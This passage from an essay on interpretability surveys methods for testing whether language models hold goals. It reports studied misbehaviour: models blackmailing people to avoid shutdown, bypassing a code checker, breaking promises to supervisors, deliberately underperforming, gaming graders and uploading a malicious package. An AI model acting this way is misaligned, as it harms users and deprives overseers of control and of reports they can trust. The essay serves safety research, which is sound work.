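The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the output of a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts on which each feature was most active, barely better than guessing. Adding the downstream features improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Even the best score was closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking, and ten groups is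 a small test.

The same method helped with a question closer to goals. In a staged scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes this as a test and refuses to use the secret. Of several features related to desperation, most connected to features about discussing it, and one connected to features about acting on it. Only boosting that one made the model resort to blackmail. This shows that boosting the feature can cause blackmail, but not that desperation drives the model in ordinary use.

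### One measurement on many prompts

A graph also identifies particular features, and investigators can check one feature on thousands of prompts without reading another graph. The test of the reward-model feature in 100 conversations checked a feature this way, but it recorded only the feature's activity. In a better test, investigators would also suppress the feature on every prompt and count how often the output changes.

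Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a measurement of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions that researchers wrote for the study. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The study analyzed how features interact in attention heads and did not begin with an attribution graph, but its last step would be the same for a feature found in one.

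Three explanations seemed plausible, and each predicted something different inside the model:

- The harmful framing changes what the model takes to be true. The "correct answer" feature should then be more active on the wrong option. In about 93% of cases, it was still more active on the right one.
- The model selects the right option and a later step reverses the choice. The attention heads that usually select the answer should then still attend to the right option. They often attended more to the wrong one.
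- Something interferes with the selection itself. This fitted the results.

The interference came from a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which in other text is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the heads that select the answer, this feature interacts with features for harmful phrases and lowers those heads' attention. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and the "correct answer" feature was negligible.

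Pushing the one feature to negative values restored accuracy to 93%, or about 120 of the 129 questions. Changing only what a subset of middle-layer heads received from that feature worked equally well. In the reverse test, weakening the "harm detection" feature on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that the model assesses harm across many layers and that one feature therefore captures only part of the assessment.

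The result is evidence against the claim that the model has a strategy of giving wrong answers to people with bad intentions. With two options, reliably following that strategy would produce accuracy well below the observed 48.1%, which is close to guessing. The two options also ended up with similar attention, which looks more like confused attention than deliberate selection of the wrong option. Before its final training, the model was unaffected by the framing and scored 100%, so the behavior arose later, though the mechanism might have existed earlier in another role.

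Suppressing the feature to negative values has the same weakness as in the chocolate example, because it reverses the feature's influence instead of only removing it. The researchers also noticed the feature on the same 129 questions they used for the steering test. The 93% is therefore good evidence that the feature can control the behavior on those questions, but weaker evidence about other ways of withholding an answer. As a first step toward the wider claim, they found that a feature for medical symptoms and features active when a user asks for help with fraud interact with "refuse and redirect" in a similar way.

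### Why predictions come first

To support the wider claim, investigators would have to run new prompts. Two precautions determine how much the results are worth.

The first step is to test a measurement on different prompts from the ones that suggested it. Suppose 1,000 features have nothing to do with a behavior, and each is active on half of all prompts at random. An investigator looks at ten prompts, some with the behavior and some without. The chance that a given feature is active on exactly the prompts with the behavior is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about one of the 1,000 features will match perfectly by luck. On ten new prompts, that feature has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same mistake in brain research, where reported correlations between brain activity and behavior were often much too large because researchers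 had used the same data to choose a brain region and to measure it.

Testing a claim on new prompts is not enough if the investigator can adjust the claim or the test to fit any result. Suppose an investigator believes that the essay-reviewing model praises weak essays to win approval, and suppresses the "user wrote this" feature on 500 new requests. Praise disappears on 200 essays and survives on 300. Afterward, the investigator could decide that the model's praise for those 300 essays was sincere, that a different layer should have been used, or that "praise" should have included faint praise. Any of these might be true, but with enough such choices, almost any result could count as support for the claim.

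A useful written prediction includes the prompts, the measurement and a number, such as "suppressing the feature will remove praise from the replies to at least 60% of the weak essays and change fewer than 5% of the replies to other requests". It should also state what would happen if a rival explanation were true. For example, if the feature only detects that the text is an essay, suppressing it should also change replies about essays by other people.

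A measurement based on an attribution graph tracks only the mechanism that the graph suggested, however carefully the investigator plans it. If the model pursues the same goal through a different mechanism on other prompts, the measured feature will be inactive there, and the investigator may miss the goal.

### Methods that don't depend on the graph

Agreement between methods is most valuable when they don't share errors. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some goal. Each of two methods is three times as likely to find signs of the goal if it exists as if it doesn't, and both find signs. If their errors are unrelated, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%. If the second method always repeats the first one's mistakes, the odds rise only to 3:9, or 25%. A transcoder and a sparse autoencoder fitted to the same text will probably share some errors because they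 lack features for the same concepts.

The tool from the auditing game, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describes activations in words and has no fixed list of features. Its descriptions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

An early version of that model sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, which could have caused the switch, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions referred to the new language well before the model wrote any of it. This led the researchers to look at the training data, where they found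 prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

Tracing the behavior to a fault in the training data extends the finding beyond the five transcripts more than further descriptions would have, because it gives a reason to expect the same behavior on unexamined prompts with similar cues. It also shows that the model learned the behavior from malformed examples and didn't need a purpose to do so.

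The tool's typical error is confabulation, or adding false details to its descriptions. Given text about a historical dynasty, it might name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right even when details were wrong, and that a point was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighboring tokens. They checked each case study with another method, such as steering, training data or attribution graphs. They also tested whether editing a description had the expected effect. For the poem about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus 4.6 then ended the line with a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of its lines were odd.

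Because nobody can check directly whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked out how a valid measure of such suspicions should behave. It should find them more often in test transcripts than in real conversations, and less often after someone makes a test more realistic. Their tool passed both checks. In a later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, it also found reasoning about grading that the model had not written down. A claim about pleasing graders needs this kind of evidence, but a description of a thought about grading does not show what the thought led the model to do.

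OpenAI researchers used a method that begins with pairs of outputs. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) gave a model the same prompt several times and collected one completion that showed a bad behavior and one that did not. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, they estimated how much less likely each completion would be if the feature's activation were replaced by its average value. The estimate is

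attribution = −(slope of the loss along the feature) × (activation − average activation)

The loss measures how unlikely a completion is under the model. If a feature's activation is 3 above average and the loss of the bad completion falls by 0.5 for each unit, the attribution is 1.5. If the loss of the good completion falls by only 0.1 per unit, its attribution is 0.3, and the difference is 1.2. The prompt and its activations are the same in both cases, so the two attributions differ only because the slopes do. The researchers averaged these differences over many prompts and selected the 100 features with the largest averages. The formula assumes that the slope stays constant between the actual and the average activation, so they tested the selected features by steering and had GPT-5 grade the results.

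They studied two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had then begun to misbehave more broadly. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs in undesirable ways. They collected 35 pairs of completions from the first and 148 from the second. In both cases, more of the selected features could steer the behavior than of the features whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

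Boosting one feature in well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than boosting any other feature tested. The feature is most active on heated political argument, and boosting it makes a model write provocative, aggressive text. Harming people and flattering them, which look like different goals, may therefore both depend partly on a dramatic tone.

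This method averages over many prompts, so it depends less on any one of them than a graph does. But it also excludes some prompts, because one that the model always misbehaves on has no good completion to compare. It ranks features without showing the steps that connect them, so it can help researchers decide where to look for a mechanism but can't show how the mechanism works.

### The laboratories change priorities

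Two large interpretability teams have moved toward this kind of practical work. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, which still seemed far out of reach, and was focusing on specific safety problems instead. The team now judges its progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress on the larger problem.

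The team's main regret was spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features, while learning little about whether the autoencoders were useful. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the researchers had expected a classifier built on readable features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. The result matters for generalizing from one set of prompts to another, because readable units had seemed likely to generalize better.

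The post's example of good practice came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in the company's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The researchers found that the earlier result was misleading without having to understand the whole model.

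The shift Lindsey describes at Anthropic came a year later. The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, and it favors research likely to be useful within 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

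Some researchers think the ambitious program deserves more patience. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the most important scientific advances rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field stopped studying neurons directly because it misread the evidence. He reexamined InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Ordinary improvements to its architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If language models are similar, researchers could study the model's own weights instead of a replacement model, although attention would still complicate the connections.

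The disagreement matters most for claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden goal. A readable account of every mechanism in the model would let someone check whether any of them served such a goal. Practical methods address one question at a time, so they can uncover a problem or explain an incident without providing that account.

### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists who reason from animals to people face the same difficulty. They study how a chemical causes disease in rats because they can't run the experiment on people. To apply the result to people, they need to know that the mechanism is much the same in both, but if they already knew how it worked in people, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). For language models, the traced prompts correspond to the rats and the untraced prompts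 to the people.

Steel replies that scientists can break the circle with partial knowledge of the new setting. They work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare animals and people only at the stages where an important difference is likely. Late stages are especially useful because an early difference can change the outcome only by affecting them. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mold poison that causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. Mouse livers are much better at neutralizing the harmful substance that the body makes from it. Scientists can compare this stage across species without exposing people to the poison, and human livers turn out to be more like those of rats, so rats are the better guide to the risk in people.

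Measuring one feature on many prompts follows this procedure closely. The investigator learns the mechanism from a few graphs, then checks a late stage, such as "refuse and redirect", on prompts without graphs. Steel's reasoning about late stages fails if a route to the outcome bypasses that stage, as the hard-wired route to "chocolate" bypassed the bias features. The investigator can detect a bypass by suppressing the feature and checking whether the behavior persists.

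Analyzing a model's weights doesn't remove the need to show that a new setting resembles the ones already studied. The weights are the same in every setting, but they don't determine on their own which features are active or where attention moves information, and both vary between prompts. Researchers can correct the weights with activation statistics, but those statistics come from particular text, so researchers still have to ask whether the new setting resembles that text.

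Text descriptions and latent attribution don't presuppose the mechanism, so they can also reveal a difference at a stage the investigator would not have thought to compare. This matters because Steel's reply depends on scientists knowing where differences are likely. Toxicologists can draw on decades of comparisons between species, but interpretability researchers know much less. Circuits for the same name-completion task varied with the order of the names in one small model and with the wording in another, which nobody could have predicted from the task.

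Unlike toxicologists, investigators can experiment directly in almost any new setting, because running a prompt takes little compute and harms nobody. The exceptions are dangerous opportunities that nobody can safely offer a model, and claims about a model's goals often concern exactly those. Suppose the virtual weights show a strong connection from a feature for "nobody is monitoring this" to a feature for copying files to an outside server. The connection might be a real mechanism that operates only under certain conditions, or it might be interference between two features that would never be active together. To tell these apart, investigators would need to know which features are active when the model really is unmonitored and has something to gain.

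## Telling a goal from a habit, a role or an unused representation

Suppose investigators have traced a random sample of the feedback requests sent to the essay-reviewing model, and transfer tests confirm that a single mechanism produces the praise in most cases. Three of the four premises behind a goal claim then look sound, because the graphs are correct, representative and alike. The purpose premise, that the mechanism promotes praise because praise wins approval, is still open because at least five other explanations fit the same graphs.

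| Rival explanation | What it would mean for the essay-reviewing model | What would count against a lasting goal of winning approval |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Signs that the user wrote the essay trigger praise directly | The model praises the essay even when the user would disapprove of praise |
| Unused representation | Features for approval are active but don't affect the reply | Changing these features leaves the replies the same |
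| Role | The model flatters only as a character it plays in certain formats | The flattery stops when the format or character changes |
| Aim within one response | The model works toward a pleasing end to this reply | The model never gives up approval now to win more later |
| Means to another goal | The model seeks approval to avoid retraining | The model stops seeking approval once it has no bearing on retraining |

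### Habits

A habit ties an action to a situation, while a goal ties it to an outcome. Psychologists distinguish the two by training rats to press a lever for food, then making the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. Rats that were pressing to get the food now press less, even in a test where no food arrives, while rats pressing out of habit continue. The equivalent test for a language model is to change which action serves the supposed goal and see whether the model switches. The hard-wired route to "chocolate" would probably count as a habit on this test.

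Investigators can also test for a goal by blocking the usual means of reaching it. They could suppress the features that promote praise and see whether the essay model wins approval in some other way, perhaps by agreeing with the user's opinions. If it doesn't, it may have no such goal, or it may be unable to find another way. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this ambiguity by first measuring how well a model does on the subtasks of a larger task, to estimate its abilities. It then treats goal-directedness as the extent to which the model uses those abilities in the full task, separate from how well it performs.

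The grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues give evidence of both a goal and a habit. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal square, made no significant difference to how well GPT-OSS-20B navigated it. That would be surprising if the model had learned moves tied to particular layouts. But when two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without the key (71.4% against 75.5%), though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal stated in the prompt doesn't always override this association.

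*Model Incrimination* (later retitled *Model Forensics*) examines whether a model's concerning action reflects bad intent or something harmless, such as confusion. The researchers built six environments in which AI agents misbehave. They read an agent's written reasoning to form hypotheses about its motives, then changed the prompt or the environment to test what each hypothesis predicted. They had no independent way to know the true motive, so they relied on agreement between separate experiments.

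In one environment, the open model Kimi K2 Thinking has to save a small change to a code library, but an automatic checker blocks it because the library already contains many errors. The model is supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the checker instead, often after reasoning that the fixes would be a lot of work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a companion post, describes a test of whether the model was avoiding effort. The rate of workarounds fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, whereas a habit of bypassing any checker that gets in the way should not depend on the amount of work. The model also understood the task, since it never advised leaving the errors alone when the researchers described the situation in the third person.

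It was harder to find out whether the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. They expected a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review more often after a workaround, but this model didn't. They treat this as weak evidence, because the model might have recognized a test, misunderstood the choice or had some other reason not to hide the workaround.

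### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Changing the outcome is difficult when the supposed goal is to please a grader, the process that scores the model's work. A model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two by changing what a model believes its grader wants. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards.

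They make two copies of a model and train each on synthetic documents, like the ones Marks and colleagues used to plant their goal. One copy reads that graders prefer a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy reads the reverse. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate them. If f is the style, the measure is

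grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the leadership doesn't) − (rate of f when the leadership prefers f and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points. A model with a fixed habit of using the style has a gap of zero, however strong the habit, and a model that follows its developers has a negative gap.

An earlier version of the test, which changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time, failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required a coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style. The new version prevents that inference by putting two parties in direct conflict. To validate it, the researchers trained three models, one each to please users, graders and the leadership. On short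 programming tasks, every gap favored the party the model had learned to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can finish the job only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents that said graders reward finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading documents that said graders reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had read about graders. Some of this effect may come from other features of the documents and not from the goal. Both sets of documents reduced the early version's promise-breaking, probably because they made honesty more prominent, and the researchers can't rule out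 that other features of the documents favor one party.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified set of inputs, because a model might reason about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary chat. Most of their evidence comes from programming. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score. A model could cheat through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without representing a grader. In practice the two may be related. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points, though a Kimi model with similar training changed much less.

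The measurement uses only outputs, so it doesn't identify the mechanism. An investigator could trace both copies on the same prompt and look for where their graphs begin to differ. If the supposed goal mechanism looks the same in both copies while the outputs differ, it is probably not what tracks the grader's preference.

### Concepts that are present but unused

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they use brain scans to work out what a person is thinking or feeling. In *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined a common form of argument that he called reverse inference. Earlier studies find that a brain region is active during some mental process, such as feeling fear. A new study finds activity in that region during a different task and concludes that people doing the task felt fear. The conclusion requires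 knowing how often the region is active when there is no fear:

P(fear | activity) = P(activity | fear) × P(fear) / [P(activity | fear) × P(fear) + P(activity | no fear) × P(no fear)]

Poldrack's example was Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. In a database of published experiments, it was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. Given even prior odds, activity there raises the probability that a person was processing language to only 69%. He concluded that reverse inference can suggest hypotheses but is weak evidence by itself unless the region is selective for the process.

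A "winning approval" feature might be active because the model is trying to win approval, but also because the essay is about flattery, the user has asked for approval, or the model has noticed an opportunity to flatter and is avoiding it. Suppose the feature is active on 80% of prompts where the model seeks approval and 20% of prompts where it doesn't, and an investigator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is seeking approval. Finding the feature active raises that probability to 31%. If the feature were active on all approval-seeking prompts, the probability would rise only to 36%. If it were still active on 80% of those prompts but only 2% of the others, the probability would rise to 82%. It is therefore more useful to show that a feature is rarely active without the motive than to show that it is always active with it.

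Interpretability researchers have some advantages over neuroscientists, since features are usually more selective than brain regions and can be tested on any text. But a neuroscientist can ask volunteers to read words and be fairly sure that they are processing language, while interpretability researchers have no independent way to know when a model is seeking approval. Models with planted goals are the closest equivalent to such a task.

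Researchers can also intervene on a feature, which is the main way to find out whether a model uses a concept or only represents it. Højmark and colleagues cite two results from Anthropic that illustrate the difference. A monitor that reads the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of awareness of graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. This shows that the concept was present. For Claude Fable 5, researchers also steered against the representation of the grader. This changed the model's behavior and lowered the rewards it earned, which is evidence that the model was using the representation.

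A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before the model began to reason, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, although some of these matches must be luck. The model seemed to be heading for the goal square on a slightly imprecise map. But when the researchers replaced the activations in one layer, at the positions from which they had decoded the maps, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once, and then only at the tokens describing the grid or the one just before the answer.

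Someone who stopped after the single-layer test might have concluded that the model did not use its map. The information at those positions may be an unused copy, while the model relies on information stored elsewhere. If suppressing an "approval" feature has no effect, an investigator should therefore try other layers and tokens, and other features for the same concept, before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept. The opposite error is also possible, because disrupting neurons that carry a general signal can change an answer even if those neurons represent nothing specific to it.

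### Roles

A language model can write as many different characters, and a motive may belong to just one of them. For example, the main bias feature in the model trained to please reward models depended on the conversation format. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors look for other features tied to this format to find a model's most ingrained characteristics. A motive that belongs to the Assistant would still matter in nearly every commercial use, so for that character, a role and a goal of the model differ mostly in scope.

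Narrower roles make a larger difference. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions partly because it treated the tests as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along. In 86% of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a prompt line telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Much of the apparent drive for self-preservation therefore depended on a role set by the prompt, although the remaining 18% needs another explanation.

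Investigators can test for a role by keeping the opportunity the same and changing the frame around it. For example, they might offer the same chance to flatter in a chat, a long agent task, a story with a different narrator and text without speaker labels. If the same mechanism appears in all four, a role is an unlikely explanation. The choice of frame matters because some changes have much larger effects than others. The post reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that instructions not to cheat did little, but that it rarely cheated when playing against a human.

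In the most serious of the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the setting was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. If it had only been playing a role in a simulation, it would probably have stopped or held back more. The result counts against that explanation for this incident, but it doesn't show whether the model was pursuing a goal of its own or only the task it had been given.

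### Aims that last for one response

Some attribution graphs contain what looks like a goal guiding the output. In the poem about the carrot, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break before the second line. The "rabbit" features also appear in the graph for the word "like", in the middle of that line, where they promote features for making comparisons. The model was writing toward a planned ending, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise the line and choose a rhyming word when it reached the end.

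Interventions support this reading. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they switched on features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the new lines ended with the chosen word. In a poem about moonlight, the model wrote "the path of a lone white rabbit". In a verse about a bot named Claude, it called the bot "helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme and makes little sense. The model reached the same target by different means in different poems, which is close to William James's test for a goal.

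In the other example, the researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. In the graph, it divides 4 by 5 and then presents the result, 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to lead to the new one. On a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it gave the correct answer whatever the person suggested.

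Lindsey and colleagues conclude that models "use these goal representations internally to select for goal-maximizing behavior". That describes each response fairly, but both targets, the word "rabbit" and the number 4, came from the prompt. "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" at the end of the first line, and a different first line produces a different planned word. Steering the "rabbit" features changed the ending only when done at the line break. The user supplied the number 4, and the model adopted whichever number replaced it.

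Most models keep no activations between conversations, so a lasting goal has to come from the weights, which would produce the same aim whenever the model had an opportunity to pursue it. The two examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can form a target and work toward it. They would be evidence of a lasting goal only if something consistent determined which targets it formed.

In the arithmetic case, the graph doesn't show what that might be. Lindsey and colleagues point out that they can't explain why the model used the person's suggestion at all, because the choice happened in the attention patterns. They guess that features for flattery or for using hints were involved. Each possibility could be tested on new prompts:

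- If the model wants to please the user, it should stop working backward when the user says, "I expect I made a mistake, and I'd be glad if you found it."
- If it treats any number offered as an answer as a hint, it should work backward even from a number that the prompt attributes to a careless stranger.
- If it wants its working to look complete, it should also invent an intermediate value when nobody suggests an answer. The model did something similar in a third example, where it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have and seemed to guess.

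These predictions concern prompts that the researchers didn't report, and the graph of the original prompt would look the same under all three explanations.

### One token and a long sequence of actions

The poem also shows why one graph covers too little of a model's behavior to identify a goal. Lindsey and colleagues needed one graph for "rabbit" and another for "like" to find a plan that lasted seven words. A goal such as winning approval or avoiding oversight would show up across many decisions, sometimes hundreds of actions apart. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists this as one difficulty in establishing motives, since most interpretability methods were developed on single tokens or single pieces of reasoning, not on long agent tasks.

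An attribution graph for one token can miss a disposition that determines the output a few tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words, then asks how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word, began to give instructions and refused only in its next sentence. The graphs for the first words of the instructions contain mostly copying and grammar features, with no strong path toward refusal. The graph for the first word of the refusal contains features for harmful requests and features that mark the start of a new sentence. Once the model had started a sentence, it nearly always finished it, and asking it to avoid punctuation delayed the refusal further. Someone who traced only the first sentence could have concluded that the model had no tendency to refuse.

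Information about a distant goal may also fade as the model gets closer to acting. In the grid experiments, a classifier could predict GPT-OSS-20B's next move 41.5% of the time from activations before it reasoned and 66.5% of the time from activations afterward. For sequences of five moves or more, the earlier activations gave better predictions, though the classifier got five moves in a row right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The decoded maps' accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. If this happens in agents generally, a graph of the token that names an action will tend to contain the next step and leave out the destination.

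An investigator who traced every token would still have to find the few choices that mattered among thousands of graphs. The post suggests finding them without graphs, by restarting the agent from different points in its run and counting how often the behavior follows. Suppose an agent bypasses a checker at the end of a 64-turn run. When the investigator restarts it 50 times from turn 32, it bypasses the checker in 10% of the new runs. When it restarts from turn 48, the rate is 80%. Halving the interval each time takes about six rounds to find the turn where the rate jumped, if there was only one jump, and the investigator can then trace that turn.

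The graph of that turn explains one choice. To connect that choice to a goal, the investigator needs graphs of several such choices, in situations where the goal would require different actions, and has to find the same features selecting the action each time. An agent that bypassed a checker, praised its own work and left an inconvenient result out of its report might have been pursuing approval throughout, or it might have had a separate reason for each step.

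### Goals held as means

A model may pursue an outcome because it leads to something else. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which values the grader's approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which seeks approval to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their definition of a reward-seeker covers both because, while supervised, both act on what they believe the grader rewards.

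Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers should behave differently when approval stops being useful, because an instrumental one has no reason to satisfy graders who can no longer affect what it cares about. Investigators could adapt the method of contrasting documents, telling one copy of a model that its scores decide how developers retrain it and another that developers record the scores but never use them. A terminal reward-seeker would follow the grader in both cases, and an instrumental one mainly in the first. The test works only if the model believes the documents. A cautious instrumental reward-seeker might also keep following the grader in case the documents were wrong, and its outputs would then match those of a terminal one.

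Graphs may not settle whether a goal is instrumental either. If features for retraining feed the features for approval, that is evidence of an instrumental goal, but the goal could be instrumental even if no such features appear. A model could learn during training that approval is useful and afterward seek it without representing the reason each time, as people do with money.

Disputes about deliberate underperformance show how hard it is to identify the further goal. OpenAI's o3 sometimes does badly on purpose in scenarios where scoring too well would affect its deployment. The researchers who reported this write, in a comment on *Why did my model do that*, a post about diagnosing models' motives, that neither following instructions nor satisfying an assumed grader fully explains it. They think the model was at least partly avoiding consequences for its deployment or its capabilities, but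 they don't claim that it was trying to preserve itself. They ran many variations of the scenario because critics often reply that the model was just confused. The critics are sometimes right, as in a close variant of one such test where DeepSeek R1 often read the description of the consequences as an instruction to underperform.

### Are there unified goals to find?

All these tests assume that a model might have a goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarizes Jack Lindsey's arguments for doubting that coherent, human-like motives are always the right description. A model might have a belief at one token and lack it at another. One circuit might drive a behavior while a different circuit represents disapproval of it. Some influences on the output may come from the underlying language model and have little to do with the Assistant character, so if Claude blackmails someone in one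 scenario, that doesn't establish that it is unethical in general.

The graphs give this view some support. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways active on almost every prompt they studied, some cooperating and some competing. Even addition relied on a collection of partial rules. In the hidden-word trick, a tendency to refuse competed with a tendency to finish the sentence, and which one prevailed depended partly on grammar.

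Behavior can be just as mixed. *Why did my model do that* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money and found in the company's documents that the main customer was using the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle, for instance by adding a warning to the email. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible reasons together. It also varied with the recipient, from 88% for the company's board to 11% for its landlords, with 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator. Concern about surveillance doesn't explain why the model would tell a regulator so much less often than a board, and concern for people with money at stake doesn't explain why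 the ethical content mattered most. Kimi K2.5 seems to have had several motives, whose weights varied with the scenario.

The post's reply resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The post defines motivations as factors that are simple to describe and help explain what a model does across a variety of contexts. By this standard, "Kimi K2 Thinking avoids effort" describes a real motive, whether one circuit or fifty produce the tendency, because the description predicted how the rate of workarounds would change with the number of errors.

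The reply makes goal claims testable for models without a central goal mechanism. But if a goal is a pattern in behavior, it need not appear in any attribution graph, and finding only small, separate mechanisms is weak evidence that the model has no goal. A pattern that emerges from many mechanisms may break down in a new situation where those mechanisms no longer promote the same behavior. A claim supported only by its predictions therefore deserves less confidence in unfamiliar situations than one also supported by evidence of a shared mechanism.

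Unity may also come in degrees, and training may increase it. The grader gap in o3 grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat. *Model Incrimination* found that reward hacking was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. Both results fit the idea that models that are more capable, or have had more reinforcement learning, organize more of their behavior around a few outcomes, though neither study set out to measure unity.

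Investigators can compare a goal with a list of habits by testing how well each predicts a model's replies to new requests. Suppose one team describes the essay model as seeking approval, and another lists twelve habits, such as praising first-time writers and softening criticism of long essays. Both teams predict the replies to the same requests before seeing them. On ordinary feedback requests, the list might do slightly better, predicting 85% of the replies while the goal predicts 80%. But if the goal still predicts 75% when users ask for jokes, legal advice or harsh criticism, and the list does no better than guessing, the goal is the better account of the model.
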